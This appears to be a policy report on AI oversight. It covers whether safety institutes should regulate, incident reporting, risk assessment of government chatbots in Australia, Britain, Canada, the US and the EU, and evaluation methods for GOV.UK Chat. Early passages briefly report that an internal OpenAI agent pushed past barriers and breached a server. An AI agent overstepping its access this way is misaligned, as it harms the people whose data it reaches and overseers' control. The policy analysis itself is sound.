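People who favour separating testing from enforcement expect companies to be more candid with testers who can't punish them. An engineer might tell a visiting tester that a safeguard fails in long conversations, but would consult a lawyer first if the tester could fine the company. Britain's air accident investigators work on a similar principle, looking for causes and leaving blame and penalties to others.

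The Medicare delay only partly supports this argument. OpenAI faced no AI regulator in Australia and could have approached an institute in confidence, but it wrote to a public mailbox at another agency. However, it found and reported the breach after reviewing old records, though no Australian AI law required the review. A company that expected a fine for every incident might search less carefully.

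A law can reduce that danger by punishing late or false reports more heavily than the incident itself, and by requiring companies to monitor their agents. Australia's proposed "failure to prevent" offence could discourage honest reporting, because a company's report might become evidence against it. The bill could counter this by letting courts count prompt reporting in the company's favour.

Voluntary access is another reason to keep the bodies apart. Companies now give the British and American institutes early versions of models, informal explanations of their training methods and other things that a law might not describe well. If the institutes could fine them, companies might supply only what the law required. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. A legal power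 over these companies depends mainly on their wanting to sell in Britain, and it does very little about a model that anyone can download.

Better access to OpenAI's models would probably not have shortened the Medicare delay. Testing agreements mostly cover models on their way to release, and this was an internal agent. A test might have shown that the model tended to push past barriers, but not that it had done so on a particular server in June. The committee treats controls on what companies run internally as a separate gap from access for testers, and the Medicare case suggests that it is right.

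Speed is another reason to keep the institute separate from the regulator, at least for testing. A company and an institute can agree on a test in weeks, and the Australian institute was testing models in its first month. A regulator might have to give notice, hear objections and defend its decision in court before the test began. For incidents, however, the informal route was slower. If Australia had had a 24-hour reporting rule like the one in Britain's cyber bill, counted from 12 August, the government would have known about the incident by 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did.

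The argument for giving testers powers is that companies are free to refuse access or report late. The Medicare delay is good evidence of late reporting, though one incident can't show how common it is. It isn't evidence of refusal, because OpenAI eventually volunteered the information. What British MPs found in 2024 is better evidence of that. Neither problem requires the same body to test and punish, because a regulator could order companies to give the institute access and fine them for late reports, leaving the institute only to test.

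An advisory institute is therefore enough for learning what a model can do, as long as companies keep supplying models. To learn what has happened inside a company, a state also needs a duty to report and somebody who can enforce it. Where companies already trust a country's testers, a separate regulator is probably the better choice for that role.

Separating the safety institute from the regulator also creates a risk that the regulator never learns what the testers know, which is part of the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint about Britain. The two bodies need a written rule, which companies can read in advance, on what the safety institute must pass on. It could keep ordinary test results confidential but have to tell the regulator within a day about a serious danger that the company refuses to fix. Companies might be a little less open as a result, but that seems acceptable because the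 institute can't protect anyone if it can never pass on bad news.

The rule also needs to cover how government departments pass on the reports they receive. Under Australia's planned duties, OpenAI would have had to tell the government about the breach, but the message could still have taken nine days to pass between departments. A single contact point, staffed at weekends and required to alert the institute the same day, would address this. It would cost far less than a regulator, and the government could set it up without waiting for a bill.

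### What the company duties leave out

None of these duties by itself ensures that anyone checks a government's own chatbot. An agency's chatbot could still give people a wrong deadline from an outdated page, even if the developer of the underlying model published its safety framework, let independent experts evaluate the model and reported every security incident on time. The developer may never learn of the mistake.

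The proposed offence in Australia wouldn't obviously help either, because it applies to a company that creates a model, and the fault here lies with the agency that chose the documents and offered the chatbot to the public. The regulator's duty to receive incident reports wouldn't obviously help if the bill limits incidents to security. A wrong answer about a deadline isn't a security breach, though it may harm the reader more than the Medicare breach harmed any patient.

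Britain has a similar gap even in cyber security. An attack in late November forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. But the Prime Minister's Office promised only to amend the cyber bill to commit ministers to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. The requirement to report a serious attack within a day may therefore apply to private companies that run essential services before it applies to the department that pays people's benefits.

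A broader regulator could cover some of these cases. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) examines discrimination, privacy, the right to a remedy and the obligations of public bodies. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reported that the committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain. That could include a firm that builds a benefits chatbot on another company's model, and perhaps the department that commissions it. Until a country has such a body, checks on a government chatbot have to come from the rules for government's own use of AI and from the department that runs the chatbot.

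## Deciding who must check a government chatbot

If no regulator inspects government chatbots, the department that runs one has to decide how much harm it could do and who should check it. Many governments now have rules for this, which are usually strictest for AI that helps to decide a case, such as a pension claim, and lighter for AI that only gives information. Lighter rules suit a chatbot that gives museum opening hours, but a wrong answer that stops someone applying for a pension can cost them as much as a wrongly rejected claim. Unlike a rejected applicant, that person gets no letter and has no right of appeal.

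### Six steps before launch

A department can take six steps to decide who must check a chatbot: describe the use, rate the harm a wrong answer can do, name the accountable official, choose the checks, publish a record and set a review date. Australia's impact assessment tool covers most of these steps, and departments elsewhere could borrow from it.

A good description names a task and a user. "A chatbot for veterans" gives a reviewer little information. "Answers veterans' questions about which payments exist, using public web pages, and declines to say whether a particular person qualifies" is much better, because a reviewer can see that people will still ask whether they qualify. In *1. Basic information*, the Digital Transformation Agency asks teams for an "elevator pitch" covering the problem, how they will use AI and the outcome they want. It helps to add what the chatbot must not do.

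The team rates each kind of risk by estimating how likely it is and how bad the consequences would be, then looking up the rating in a matrix. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Inherent risk assessment*, the highest rating in any category becomes the overall rating, and a team that is unsure or divided must choose the higher one. A chatbot with a high risk of discrimination is therefore high-risk even if every other category is low, whereas averaging the ratings would hide that risk.

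Teams can easily underrate the likelihood of harm if they consider one answer at a time. If one answer in 2,000 wrongly tells somebody that they don't qualify for a payment, a chatbot that answers 400,000 questions a year would mislead about 200 people. The team should rate the chance of harm over a year of use and ask whether the agency can undo it. An agency can often backdate a late payment, but it may have no power to extend a deadline that has passed.

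Under the Australian tool, one officer completes the assessment and another approves it. The tool also suggests recording who has the authority to stop the system. A public chatbot also needs a content owner, who should come from the service agency. Preferably, the approving officer's own targets should not depend on the launch date.

The checks a chatbot needs depend on who could catch a mistake. If a trained official reads every answer, the department can sample what the official lets through. If nobody does, specialists need to check answers before launch and keep reading real conversations afterwards. An AI agent also needs limits on what it can do, because a correct explanation doesn't help if the agent has submitted the wrong form.

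The record should tell an outsider what the chatbot does, who owns it, who checked it and what they found. IMDA's *Transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots*, which covers commercial chatbots in Singapore, recommends giving users a short information card similar to a medical label, and a government could put one beside its own chatbot. The record should also keep its old versions. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education* uses an AI model to compare versions of an Australian agency's published statement. In April 2026 it found that the department had dropped a commitment that the public would not deal with a chatbot when contacting it. This doesn't prove that the department plans to use one, but few people would have noticed the change by reading only the new statement.

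The department should repeat the assessment whenever the model, the rules or the users change, not only on a set review date, because a supplier may replace the model a month after a review. The contract should require the supplier to tell the department when the model changes.

### Australia's policy and its review committee

Version 2.0 of Australia's policy on responsible AI in government took effect on 15 December 2025. It binds the main federal departments and agencies and encourages government-owned corporate bodies to follow it, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025). Defence and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

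A use of AI is "in scope" if it meets any of the five criteria in *Appendix A* of the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) policy. One criterion is that the public may deal with the AI, or be significantly affected by it, without human review. A public-facing chatbot is therefore in scope even if it only gives information. The other four criteria are harm that is more than insignificant, material influence on administrative decisions, the use of personal or classified data, and a DTA declaration that the use is of elevated risk.

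For a chatbot in scope, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires the agency to finish an impact assessment before deployment, apply the agreed safeguards, enter the use in an internal register and monitor it. If the assessment rates the chatbot high-risk, the agency must also put a board or senior executive in charge, report the use to the DTA and review it at least every 12 months. An information chatbot may or may not be rated high-risk, depending on its subject.

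The deadlines leave a gap because agencies have until 15 December 2026 to start assessing new uses, and until 30 April 2027 to decide which existing uses are in scope. An agency that launched a chatbot in October 2026 may have had six months to decide whether the policy covered it, although the DTA asks agencies to act earlier where they can.

Agencies also have an AI technical standard, which covers systems from purchase or design through to use. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added a supplement on AI agents in June. Project teams should look for engineering requirements in the standard and for who is responsible in the policy.

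The job titles are easy to confuse. An agency's chief AI officer promotes AI, while its "accountable official" remains responsible for governance and assurance. About five weeks before the deadline of 30 June 2026, the Department of Finance knew of chief AI officers in only 37 of the 104 entities that had to have one. If a small agency gives both jobs to one person, that person must both promote a chatbot and judge whether it is ready.

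The AI Review Committee gives a non-binding second opinion on the riskiest uses. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced the committee's six members on 22 June. The DTA's chief executive chairs it, and the others include the privacy commissioner, the national cyber security coordinator and Kate Conroy, who runs the AI Safety Institute. The committee advises on new uses before deployment if their remaining risk is high, or if the agency considers them very sensitive, complex or novel. It can also review a serious incident once the agency has finished its own response.

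The policy's extra duties depend on *inherent* risk, the risk before the team adds new safeguards, while referral to the committee depends on *residual* risk, the risk the team thinks remains afterwards. A team could rate its benefits chatbot high at first, add warnings, links and a helpline number, and then rate it medium. The DTA would still be told about the chatbot, but the committee might never review it, because the people most eager to launch it had judged the remaining risk.

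New South Wales is stricter. iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reported that the state's framework automatically treats a public-facing chatbot as high-risk if it collects sensitive personal information or influences advice. The agency must then complete privacy, security, legal and accessibility checks and refer the chatbot to the state's own AI Review Committee. Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework* notes that an agency can't decide for itself that nothing more is needed after the assessment. A chatbot that explains benefits very probably influences advice, so a New South Wales agency would have to refer it to the committee, though a federal agency might not have to refer the same chatbot for review.

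### Britain, Canada, the United States and the European Union

Britain relies on guidance and publication. The government's 2025 AI Playbook gives departments ten principles, including meaningful human control at the right stages. Officials can't read every answer from a public chatbot, so in practice this means controlling what the chatbot may answer and reading samples afterwards. The playbook has no separate legal tier for high-risk systems.

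The firmer British requirement is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a standard form for telling the public about a tool. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact with the public directly. A public-facing chatbot therefore needs a record even if it makes no decisions. According to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), the government began extending the requirement across departments in March 2024, first asking each to list its tools.

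*Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* lets a department meet the requirement by either publishing a record or showing how it plans to publish one, so a chatbot could be in use before its record is published. *Document type*, a page of GOV.UK's technical documentation, counts 155 records. Nobody outside government knows how many tools should be in the register, so outsiders can't tell from this count how complete it is. The Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector AI* (2024) called for a legal duty to publish, and for a link to the register wherever people come across such a tool. The link would cost almost nothing and would reach the people who most need the record.

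Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Departments complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which determines which of four impact levels applies to the system. Systems at the higher levels need outside peer review, and a person must make the final decision. The directive doesn't normally cover a chatbot that only explains the rules for a benefit, but it does cover one that tells an officer which claims look doubtful.

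The American rules use a similar test. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directs agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact AI", including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with legal or similarly serious effects. An information service such as America.gov probably falls outside that definition as long as it only answers questions. Agencies may also be able to argue that staff tools fall outside it, because an official who relies heavily on a chatbot's summary can still say it was not the principal basis for the decision.

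The EU AI Act has two levels of duty that can apply to a government chatbot. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires that people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. The high-risk level covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, and it adds duties on data, records and human oversight. These duties were due on the same date, but the EU has moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for such uses, so a department should confirm the date in the current text. A chatbot that recites the eligibility rules is normally outside the high-risk level, but it is much harder to exclude one that asks about a person's income and savings and then says whether they qualify.

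| Rules | What triggers the stricter tier | Chatbot that only gives information |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, federal | A high rating in the agency's own assessment | Public-facing: in scope, but high-risk only if rated so |
| New South Wales | A high or critical rating; automatic for some public chatbots | Inside if it influences advice or collects sensitive information |
| United Kingdom | No separate legal tier | Public-facing: needs a transparency record |
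| Canada | Making or supporting an administrative decision, with duties rising by level | Normally outside |
| United States | Being a principal basis for a decision with serious effects | Normally outside |
| European Union | Listed uses, such as evaluating eligibility for benefits | Normally outside, but must disclose that it is AI |

The Canadian, American and EU rules apply mainly when an official makes a decision, so they tend not to cover people who never apply. Australia and Britain cover more of these cases because their rules consider whether the public uses the tool directly. Departments in the other systems can voluntarily cover them too, by rating a chatbot on the harm a wrong answer could cause.

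### GovAI Chat, used by staff

Australia's staff assistant is a good test of the procedure because staff can use it for many things. It offers models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Mistral through one government service, and can search a list of trusted websites. It keeps access logs, and the models' suppliers can't train on what staff enter. A senior security officer at the Department of Finance had to authorise the trials before they began, according to the Australian Government.

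The alpha trial ran from 28 April to 30 June 2026, and the beta trial opened on 27 July. GovAI, the programme that runs the service, asks participants to use it for an hour a week in their ordinary work and warns them to expect bugs. The beta still accepts only public information and information marked OFFICIAL, the label for routine government business. AAP's *Purpose-built public servant chatbot in federal AI push* had reported that rollout was expected by the end of 2026, which leaves little time to learn from the beta.

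"An assistant for public servants" is too broad a description to rate for risk. An awkward email does little harm, but if an officer asks for a summary of a disability claim and the summary omits a medical report, the claimant may lose the payment. For general-purpose tools, the policy lets an agency rate each use separately or rate the whole tool at the level of its riskiest use. Rating the whole tool is simpler, but it would impose heavy checks on drafting emails. Most agencies would do better to approve a list of low-risk tasks and require a separate assessment before anyone uses the tool on individual cases.

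The Department of Finance should have an official accountable for the service, and each agency should have one accountable for how its staff use it. Finance can check security, logging and the choice of models, but it can't know whether a summary has left out a fact that matters to a veteran's claim.

The main check is the public servant who reads the answer. Wright, the product manager, writes that a person with relevant expertise will always be part of the process, and that users can export a conversation to show reviewers how AI influenced their work. The export is useful if the user remembers to make it. The OECD lists time saved, satisfaction and how many people return among the trial's measures. Time saved can mislead on its own, because the fastest users may be the ones who skip the checking. The trial could also sample finished documents and count the errors the responsible person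 missed.

Finance could publish the independent assessment that the programme board was to consider before approving the beta. As part of the wider AI plan, the government also intends to create a shared register of completed assessments so that agencies don't repeat one another's work (Australian Government, *Tools*). Sharing security assessments would save a lot of work, but sharing impact assessments would help less, since the same tool has different consequences in a museum and a benefits office.

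The natural time for a new assessment is when GovAI Chat begins to accept information with the security classification PROTECTED. Finance had expected to complete accreditation for this in the third quarter of 2026. The change would clearly bring the tool within the policy's criteria and make a leak more harmful.

### A public chatbot on benefits

Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs put an AI search tool on its website that uses an OpenAI model to answer in plain English from published information. iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs trials AI-enabled search* called it the first public trial of its kind by a federal agency. In Britain, Horton (2026) reported in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* that people asked about benefits during the pilots of GOV.UK Chat, which the government opened to users of the GOV.UK app in May 2026.

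Suppose an Australian agency wants a chatbot that explains disability and carer payments. The description should specify whether the chatbot will consider a person's circumstances. If someone writes "I work 12 hours a week, can I still get this?", a reply that gives the general limit is information, while a reply of "no" is very close to a decision, though the person reading it won't care about the difference.

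A low rating would be hard to justify here, because many users will be ill, short of money or short of time, and no official will see the chatbot's answers before they do. When Gallagher, the finance minister, launched the government's plan, she promised that human oversight would be "always present" (Gallagher, in *Whole of Government AI Plan released*), but people can oversee this chatbot only before and after each conversation. The agency should rate the inherent risk high and refer the chatbot to the AI Review Committee as a sensitive use, even if its safeguards reduce the remaining risk to medium.

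The accountable owner should come from the agency that pays the benefits. Its specialists should write the expected answers and approve the list of questions that the chatbot hands to a person. People will type in medical details that nobody asked for, so a privacy officer should check what happens when they do. An outside group should also test the chatbot, preferably one that includes disabled people and carers, who know how they would phrase a question. The chat window should link directly to the record, and the agency should schedule a review every year and for each change in payment rates.

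An agency can also decide not to build a public chatbot. According to the summary in APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*, the department's published statement rules out direct interaction between its AI and the public and requires a person to check every output. This avoids the hardest part of the problem but leaves people with the existing websites and telephone queues.

### An agent that files a claim

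Ukraine is an example of where government chatbots are heading. Its government has added an assistant to Diia, the national app for public services. Biometric Update's *Chatbots to assume active role in government operations* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, describing the assistant as an agent that provides services inside the chat.

For an agent, the description has to distinguish between filling in a form, submitting it and deciding the claim. An agent that fills in a form and waits for the person to read and submit it is not much riskier than a good chatbot. Submitting the form is riskier, because a wrong answer about income could lead to an overpayment, a debt and perhaps an accusation of dishonesty. If the agent also decides the claim, the agency generally needs explicit authority in legislation, according to the DTA's guidance on decisions under an Act, and should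 take legal advice first.

The rating should therefore depend on the most serious action the agent can technically take. Instructing an agent not to submit anything without a person's approval helps, but an agent without the access rights to submit is much safer. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle* requires agencies to make a human accountable for an agent's decisions and to maintain human oversight. It also lists ways for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. The same agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* adds controls such as a kill switch and a way to restore the last safe state.

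An agency should also decide in advance how it will treat people whose claims the agent files late or wrongly, because restoring a database doesn't undo a missed deadline. The simplest rule is to date the claim from the day the person asked the agent to file it. The benefits agency has to set this rule, perhaps with legislation, because no software team can guarantee it.

The standard suggests recording an agent's step-by-step reasoning as a form of explanation. Such reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, so the agency also needs a log of what the person said, what the agent entered, what the person approved and what the agent sent. Before launch, an outside body should try to make the agent file a claim without consent or for the wrong person. Agencies should assess every new permission as a new use instead of waiting for the yearly review.

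In Canada, the United States and the EU, an agent that only submits a form may fall outside the stricter tier because an official makes the decision later. That seems wrong for a system that can put false statements into someone's official record.

### What a safety institute's help covers

The best-documented case of an institute helping with a government chatbot is the AI Security Institute's work on safeguards and red-teaming for GOV.UK Chat, in which Anthropic also took part. In an answer to Parliament, published on Parallel Parliament, the minister who described this work said the system had blocked every attempt to get around its safeguards during a pilot in October 2025.

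This is good news about misuse, but how good depends on the number of attempts, which the answer didn't include. If testers make n independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, which is 6% for 50 attempts and 0.3% for 1,000. Users' casual attempts are also a weaker test than a week of work by a skilled attacker.

A perfect score would not show that the advice is right. The minister said that user testing and "independent evaluation" assess the chatbot's effectiveness, but did not name the evaluator. Anthropic also takes part in the work, and as the supplier it knows the model better than anyone else, but it has a commercial interest in the government continuing to use it.

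The American centre's work on the USAi staff platform comes closer to addressing usefulness, but federal agencies remain responsible for their own evaluations. Singapore's and Japan's institutes have mainly contributed methods that a department can use for its own chatbot, though publishing these methods doesn't show that anyone has applied them.

Australia's institute gained a formal link with public services when Conroy joined the AI Review Committee. She can share what her testers know about frontier models and ask whether an agency has tested an AI agent properly. But she is one of six members, and the committee advises on proposals, which doesn't commit the institute's staff to testing anything. A department that wants an institute's help should ask in writing, specifying the system, the risks and the date, and should find someone else to check the advice.

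### The builder, a central unit or an outside body

A chatbot's builders can check it faster than anyone else because they have the logs, understand the design and can fix a fault the same day. They can also work on a scale that outsiders rarely match. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. But the same organisation chose what to measure, judged the results and wanted to launch. Its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* describes the evidence that the tool helps people as clear, and says that this gave the team the confidence to widen access. The team may well be right, but an outsider might have asked how many people the chatbot would mislead at the new scale.

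A central unit can compare chatbots across departments and notice when several have the same fault, but its capacity is limited. Suppose a check takes a chatbot's builders 20 person-weeks, and anyone else needs four more to learn how the system works. Eight people, roughly what Australia's central governance money would pay for, could complete about 17 checks a year if they did nothing else and took no leave. Checking one chatbot in each of the 104 entities would take them six years.

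Outsiders have less reason to protect the project, but they cost more and need contracts, security clearance and access to data. The table uses the same invented workloads, at A$250,000 per person a year, and assumes an outside firm charges twice as much.

| Who checks | Cost of one check | Speed | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | A$96,000 | Fastest; runs alongside development | Wants to launch, and judges its own work |
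| Central unit | A$115,000 | Depends on the queue | May also be responsible for promoting AI |
| Outside firm | A$231,000 | Slowest to start | May want more work from the department |

For a chatbot that costs A$20 million, the cheapest and most expensive checks differ in price by less than 1% of the budget. Cost is therefore a poor reason to avoid an outside check of a large public service, though it is a fair objection for a small tool. Delay is a better objection, but a department can reduce it by signing the contract for the check while the team is still building the chatbot.

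Australia's federal committee is closer to a central unit than to an outside body. Before it was set up, iTnews' *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee* reported that all its members would come from within the public service. The DTA's chief executive chairs the committee, and the DTA also shares the funding to build GovAI and GovAI Chat. If GovAI Chat came before the committee, the chair would be judging his own agency's programme and should step aside. The privacy commissioner's presence helps because she holds an independent office, but her expertise is in privacy, not in whether a summary of a benefits claim is accurate.

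The New South Wales committee is more independent. Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* lists 12 members, ten of them from outside government, including the chair, Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner. Agencies must refer high-risk and critical systems to the committee but keep the final decision. Outside experts have interests too, and one member runs the Gradient Institute, which has done paid research for the federal government. Such ties are normal in a country with few specialists, and a published register of interests would address most of the concern.

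The state also limits the delay by using a new assessment that takes less than half an hour, down from days, and sending only the riskier systems on to the committee. But reviewing documents can't replace a test. If the agency's own figures are wrong, even sensible advice from the committee may not fit the actual chatbot.

Departments can combine these arrangements. The builders should test every chatbot. For a staff assistant on low-risk tasks, a central unit can set the minimum requirements and inspect a few agencies each year. For a benefits chatbot, or any agent that can submit a claim, an outside body should write some new questions and rerun a fifth of the builders' tests. At the rates above, the outside body's work would take eight person-weeks and add about A$77,000 to the cost of the builders' own work, for a total of A$173,000. Having an outside firm do everything would cost A$231,000.

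The central unit should choose the outside body, even if the department pays, because a firm that hopes for another contract may soften its report for the customer that picked it. The outside body doesn't need a veto. But if it advises against a launch and the department launches anyway, the department should publish the advice and its own reasons the same day, under the name of the official who approved the chatbot.

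## Testing a chatbot before the public uses it

Testers have to decide what to ask a chatbot, what counts as a right answer and how many mistakes are too many. GOV.UK Chat is a good case study because its builder, the Government Digital Service, has described its testing in some detail. Development began in 2023, more than 10,000 people tried the chatbot in two public pilots, and the government officially launched it in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026.

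Few tools need every kind of test. The Central Digital and Data Office's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) introduces a British framework that lets teams choose tests to suit the type of system, its use and its risk. A few dozen questions and one careful reader could be enough to test a chatbot that gives museum opening hours, but one that covers tax and benefits needs much more testing.

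### Questions and expected answers

The best test questions are ones people have already asked. Testers can find them in call-centre records, website searches, complaints and the logs of any pilot. They should remove personal details but keep spelling mistakes and rambling, because users don't write like officials. They should also hide some of the questions from the builders, who might otherwise unintentionally tune the chatbot to the test.

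Most test questions should match what users actually ask, so that the average score reflects the quality of the answers they will get. The test should also include extra questions on subjects where mistakes could do serious harm, even if few people ask about them, and questions in other languages. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) compares chatbots' answers to American election questions across languages, and a British team could do the same for Welsh.

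Next, specialists write down what a correct answer must contain. For GOV.UK Chat, content designers wrote example answers and experts at the tax authority scored the chatbot's accuracy, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*. A list of facts is often easier to mark against than an example answer, because two good answers can be worded very differently.

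For the question "Can I get the Sure Start Maternity Grant?", about a one-off payment towards the costs of a baby, the essential facts might be who qualifies, when to claim and that the grant isn't available in Scotland. An answer that leaves out an essential fact fails, even if it is well written. Some statements should be forbidden, such as a promise that this particular person will get the money. A link to the form could be optional.

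Two specialists should review each list. If they disagree about the right answer, the official guidance may be unclear, and no change to the chatbot will fix that. Each list also needs an owner who updates it when the rules change, or correct answers will start to count as errors.

### GOV.UK Chat's six criteria

The GOV.UK Chat team judged each new version on six criteria, which *Developing GOV.UK Chat* defines. The failures in the table are invented examples, and all involve a self-employed person who asks when to pay a tax bill.

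| Criterion | Definition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer strictly follows the GOV.UK content that the system retrieved | Adds a tip about expenses that none of the retrieved pages contains |
| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the system handles out-of-scope questions correctly | Explains how to register for tax instead of when to pay |
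| Factual accuracy | Every fact matches GOV.UK sources | Gives October as the deadline instead of January |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all necessary details | Gives the January deadline but omits a second payment due in July |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | Gives the right date on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday |
| Reputational safety | The system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content | Adds a joke about hiding income from the tax office |

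Each change to the chatbot had to improve at least one criterion without making any of the others worse. This rule is sensible because improving one criterion can worsen another. For example, a longer answer is more likely to be complete, but it can also contain more unsupported claims.

An answer that repeats an outdated web page can meet all six criteria, so the specialists who write the expected answers should base them on the rules and use the web page only as a check.

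A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so its reliability needs a separate test. Testers can ask each question five times and count the questions for which all five answers pass. If each answer has an independent 90% chance of passing, about 59% of questions (0.9⁵) will pass all five times.

### Scoring by people and by a second model

Experts can't reread hundreds of answers every time the builders change an instruction, so most teams use a second LLM as a judge. The Government Digital Service's *govuk-chat-evaluation* feeds questions to one part of the system at a time, collects the results and compares them with the expected ones. Its judges include Amazon's Nova models, while the answers come from Anthropic's Claude. Using a judge from a different company is wise because a model may favour answers that resemble its own.

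Automatic scoring tools make mistakes that a person would spot at once. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (2025) reports that the developers' scoring tool often failed good answers, apparently because they were much longer or shorter than the expected ones. A team that trusted such scores might spend weeks changing answers that were already good.

Testers therefore need to check the judge against experts, but the percentage of answers on which the two agree can be very misleading. Suppose experts fail 20 of 200 answers, and the judge catches only eight of those 20 and wrongly fails eight good answers. The judge and the experts agree on 180 answers, or 90%, even though the judge missed 12 of the 20 bad ones. A judge that passed every answer would also agree with the experts 90% of the time.

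Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here the experts pass 90% of the answers and the judge passes 92%, so by chance they would agree on 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.08, or 83.6%. They actually agree on 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836), or about 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Launching a benefits chatbot on the basis of this judge's ratings would be a mistake. Testers should also measure how well two experts agree with each other, because the judge is unlikely to agree with the experts more than they do.

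The Government Digital Service tests its chatbot with both experts and automatic tools. In the first pilot, on the web, its reviewers scored 1,084 answers and 419 whole conversations by hand. In the second, inside the app, they reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions. Its summary of the pilots includes no figure for how often the automatic judge and the experts agreed. Any department that publishes an accuracy score should publish this agreement rate beside it.

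### What 90% accuracy means

The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest, and credits both its data scientists and better models. Some of the gain could come from a change in the questions, since it is unclear from the summary whether both benchmarks used the same set.

Assessors rated an answer accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content. The 10% rated inaccurate therefore includes many answers that were correct but incomplete, as well as false ones. The published results don't separate the two, so outsiders can't tell how often the chatbot gives false information.

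Incomplete answers should count as failures. Suppose a man asks whether he can claim Carer's Allowance for looking after his mother, and the chatbot correctly lists every condition except the limit on his earnings. He claims, earns too much and later has to pay the money back. An incomplete answer can be harder to notice than a false one, because he can check every sentence against the guidance and find no mistake.

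It helps if a chatbot says when its answer is incomplete. When GOV.UK doesn't contain a full answer, GOV.UK Chat gives a partial one and points to the closest guidance. An answer that says it covers only England is much safer than one that leaves out Scotland without saying so, and testers should score the two differently.

Any score from a sample has a margin of error. If a share p of n sampled answers is correct, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a chatbot that scores 90% on 1,000 reviewed answers, the margin is about 2 percentage points, so its true accuracy probably lies between 88% and 92%. With 50 answers on one topic, the margin for the same score is about 8 points, giving a range of 82% to 98%.

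A good overall score is weak evidence that a chatbot's answers about benefits are good, which matters because people ask about one topic at a time. The GOV.UK app groups its content into 11 areas, including benefits, tax and driving. If testers divided 1,000 answers equally among them, each area would have about 91 answers and a margin of error of 6 points. Reducing each margin to 3 points would take about 384 answers per area, or more than 4,200 in all.

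In a national service, even a small failure rate can affect many answers. GOV.UK Chat now answers 88% of the questions that government guidance covers. At the latest rates, it would have answered about 22,900 of the 26,000 questions in the two pilots, and about 2,300 of those answers would have fallen short. These figures are only illustrative, because guidance didn't cover some of the pilot questions and the early versions were less accurate.

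In a follow-up survey, 73% of app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. But the app study analysed only 45 survey responses, and the percentages match 33 and 29 people out of 45. If they come from those responses, the margins of error are about 13 and 14 percentage points. Satisfaction also doesn't measure accuracy, because users can be pleased with a clear answer that is wrong.

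Testers can learn more by watching what people do. In the web pilot, 99 people each tried five timed tasks with GOV.UK Chat. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* examined how using AI to look up politics affected people's knowledge. A department could ask users after a session which form they would send and by what date, then compare their answers with the rules.

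### Why an average misleads

In an accuracy score, a wrong page title counts as much as a wrong benefit deadline. Suppose a department tests two chatbots on the same 1,000 questions and roughly estimates the cost of each kind of mistake. All the numbers are invented.

| Type of mistake | Harm per mistake | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless slip | £2 | 40 | 85 |
| Wasted journey or phone call | £30 | 12 | 14 |
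| Missed benefit deadline | £1,500 | 8 | 1 |
| **Accuracy** | | **94%** | **90%** |
| **Average harm per answer** | | **£12.44** | **£2.09** |

Chatbot A is more accurate but causes six times as much harm, nearly all of it from eight wrong deadlines. A department that compared only accuracy would buy the more harmful chatbot.

The last row is a harm-weighted score. Testers give each answer a weight w, which is zero if the answer is correct, and divide the total by the number of answers N:

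> Harm per answer = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) ÷ N

People will disagree about the weights, and no formula can settle how many wasted phone calls are as bad as one lost payment, so the department should check whether the result holds under different weights. In this example, Chatbot A comes out ahead only if a missed deadline costs less than about £21, so the exact figure hardly matters. The agency that pays the benefit should set the weights before anyone has seen the results, preferably with help from claimants.

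A harder problem is that the score depends on a few rare mistakes. With counts as small as eight and one, a second test could easily give a different gap. Testers can solve this by making deadline questions a much larger share of the test than of real traffic, then correcting for this when calculating the average. If six of 600 deadline answers are wrong, the average harm is £15 per deadline question. If deadlines make up 2% of real questions, they add 30p to the average harm across all questions.

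### Refusals and clarifying questions

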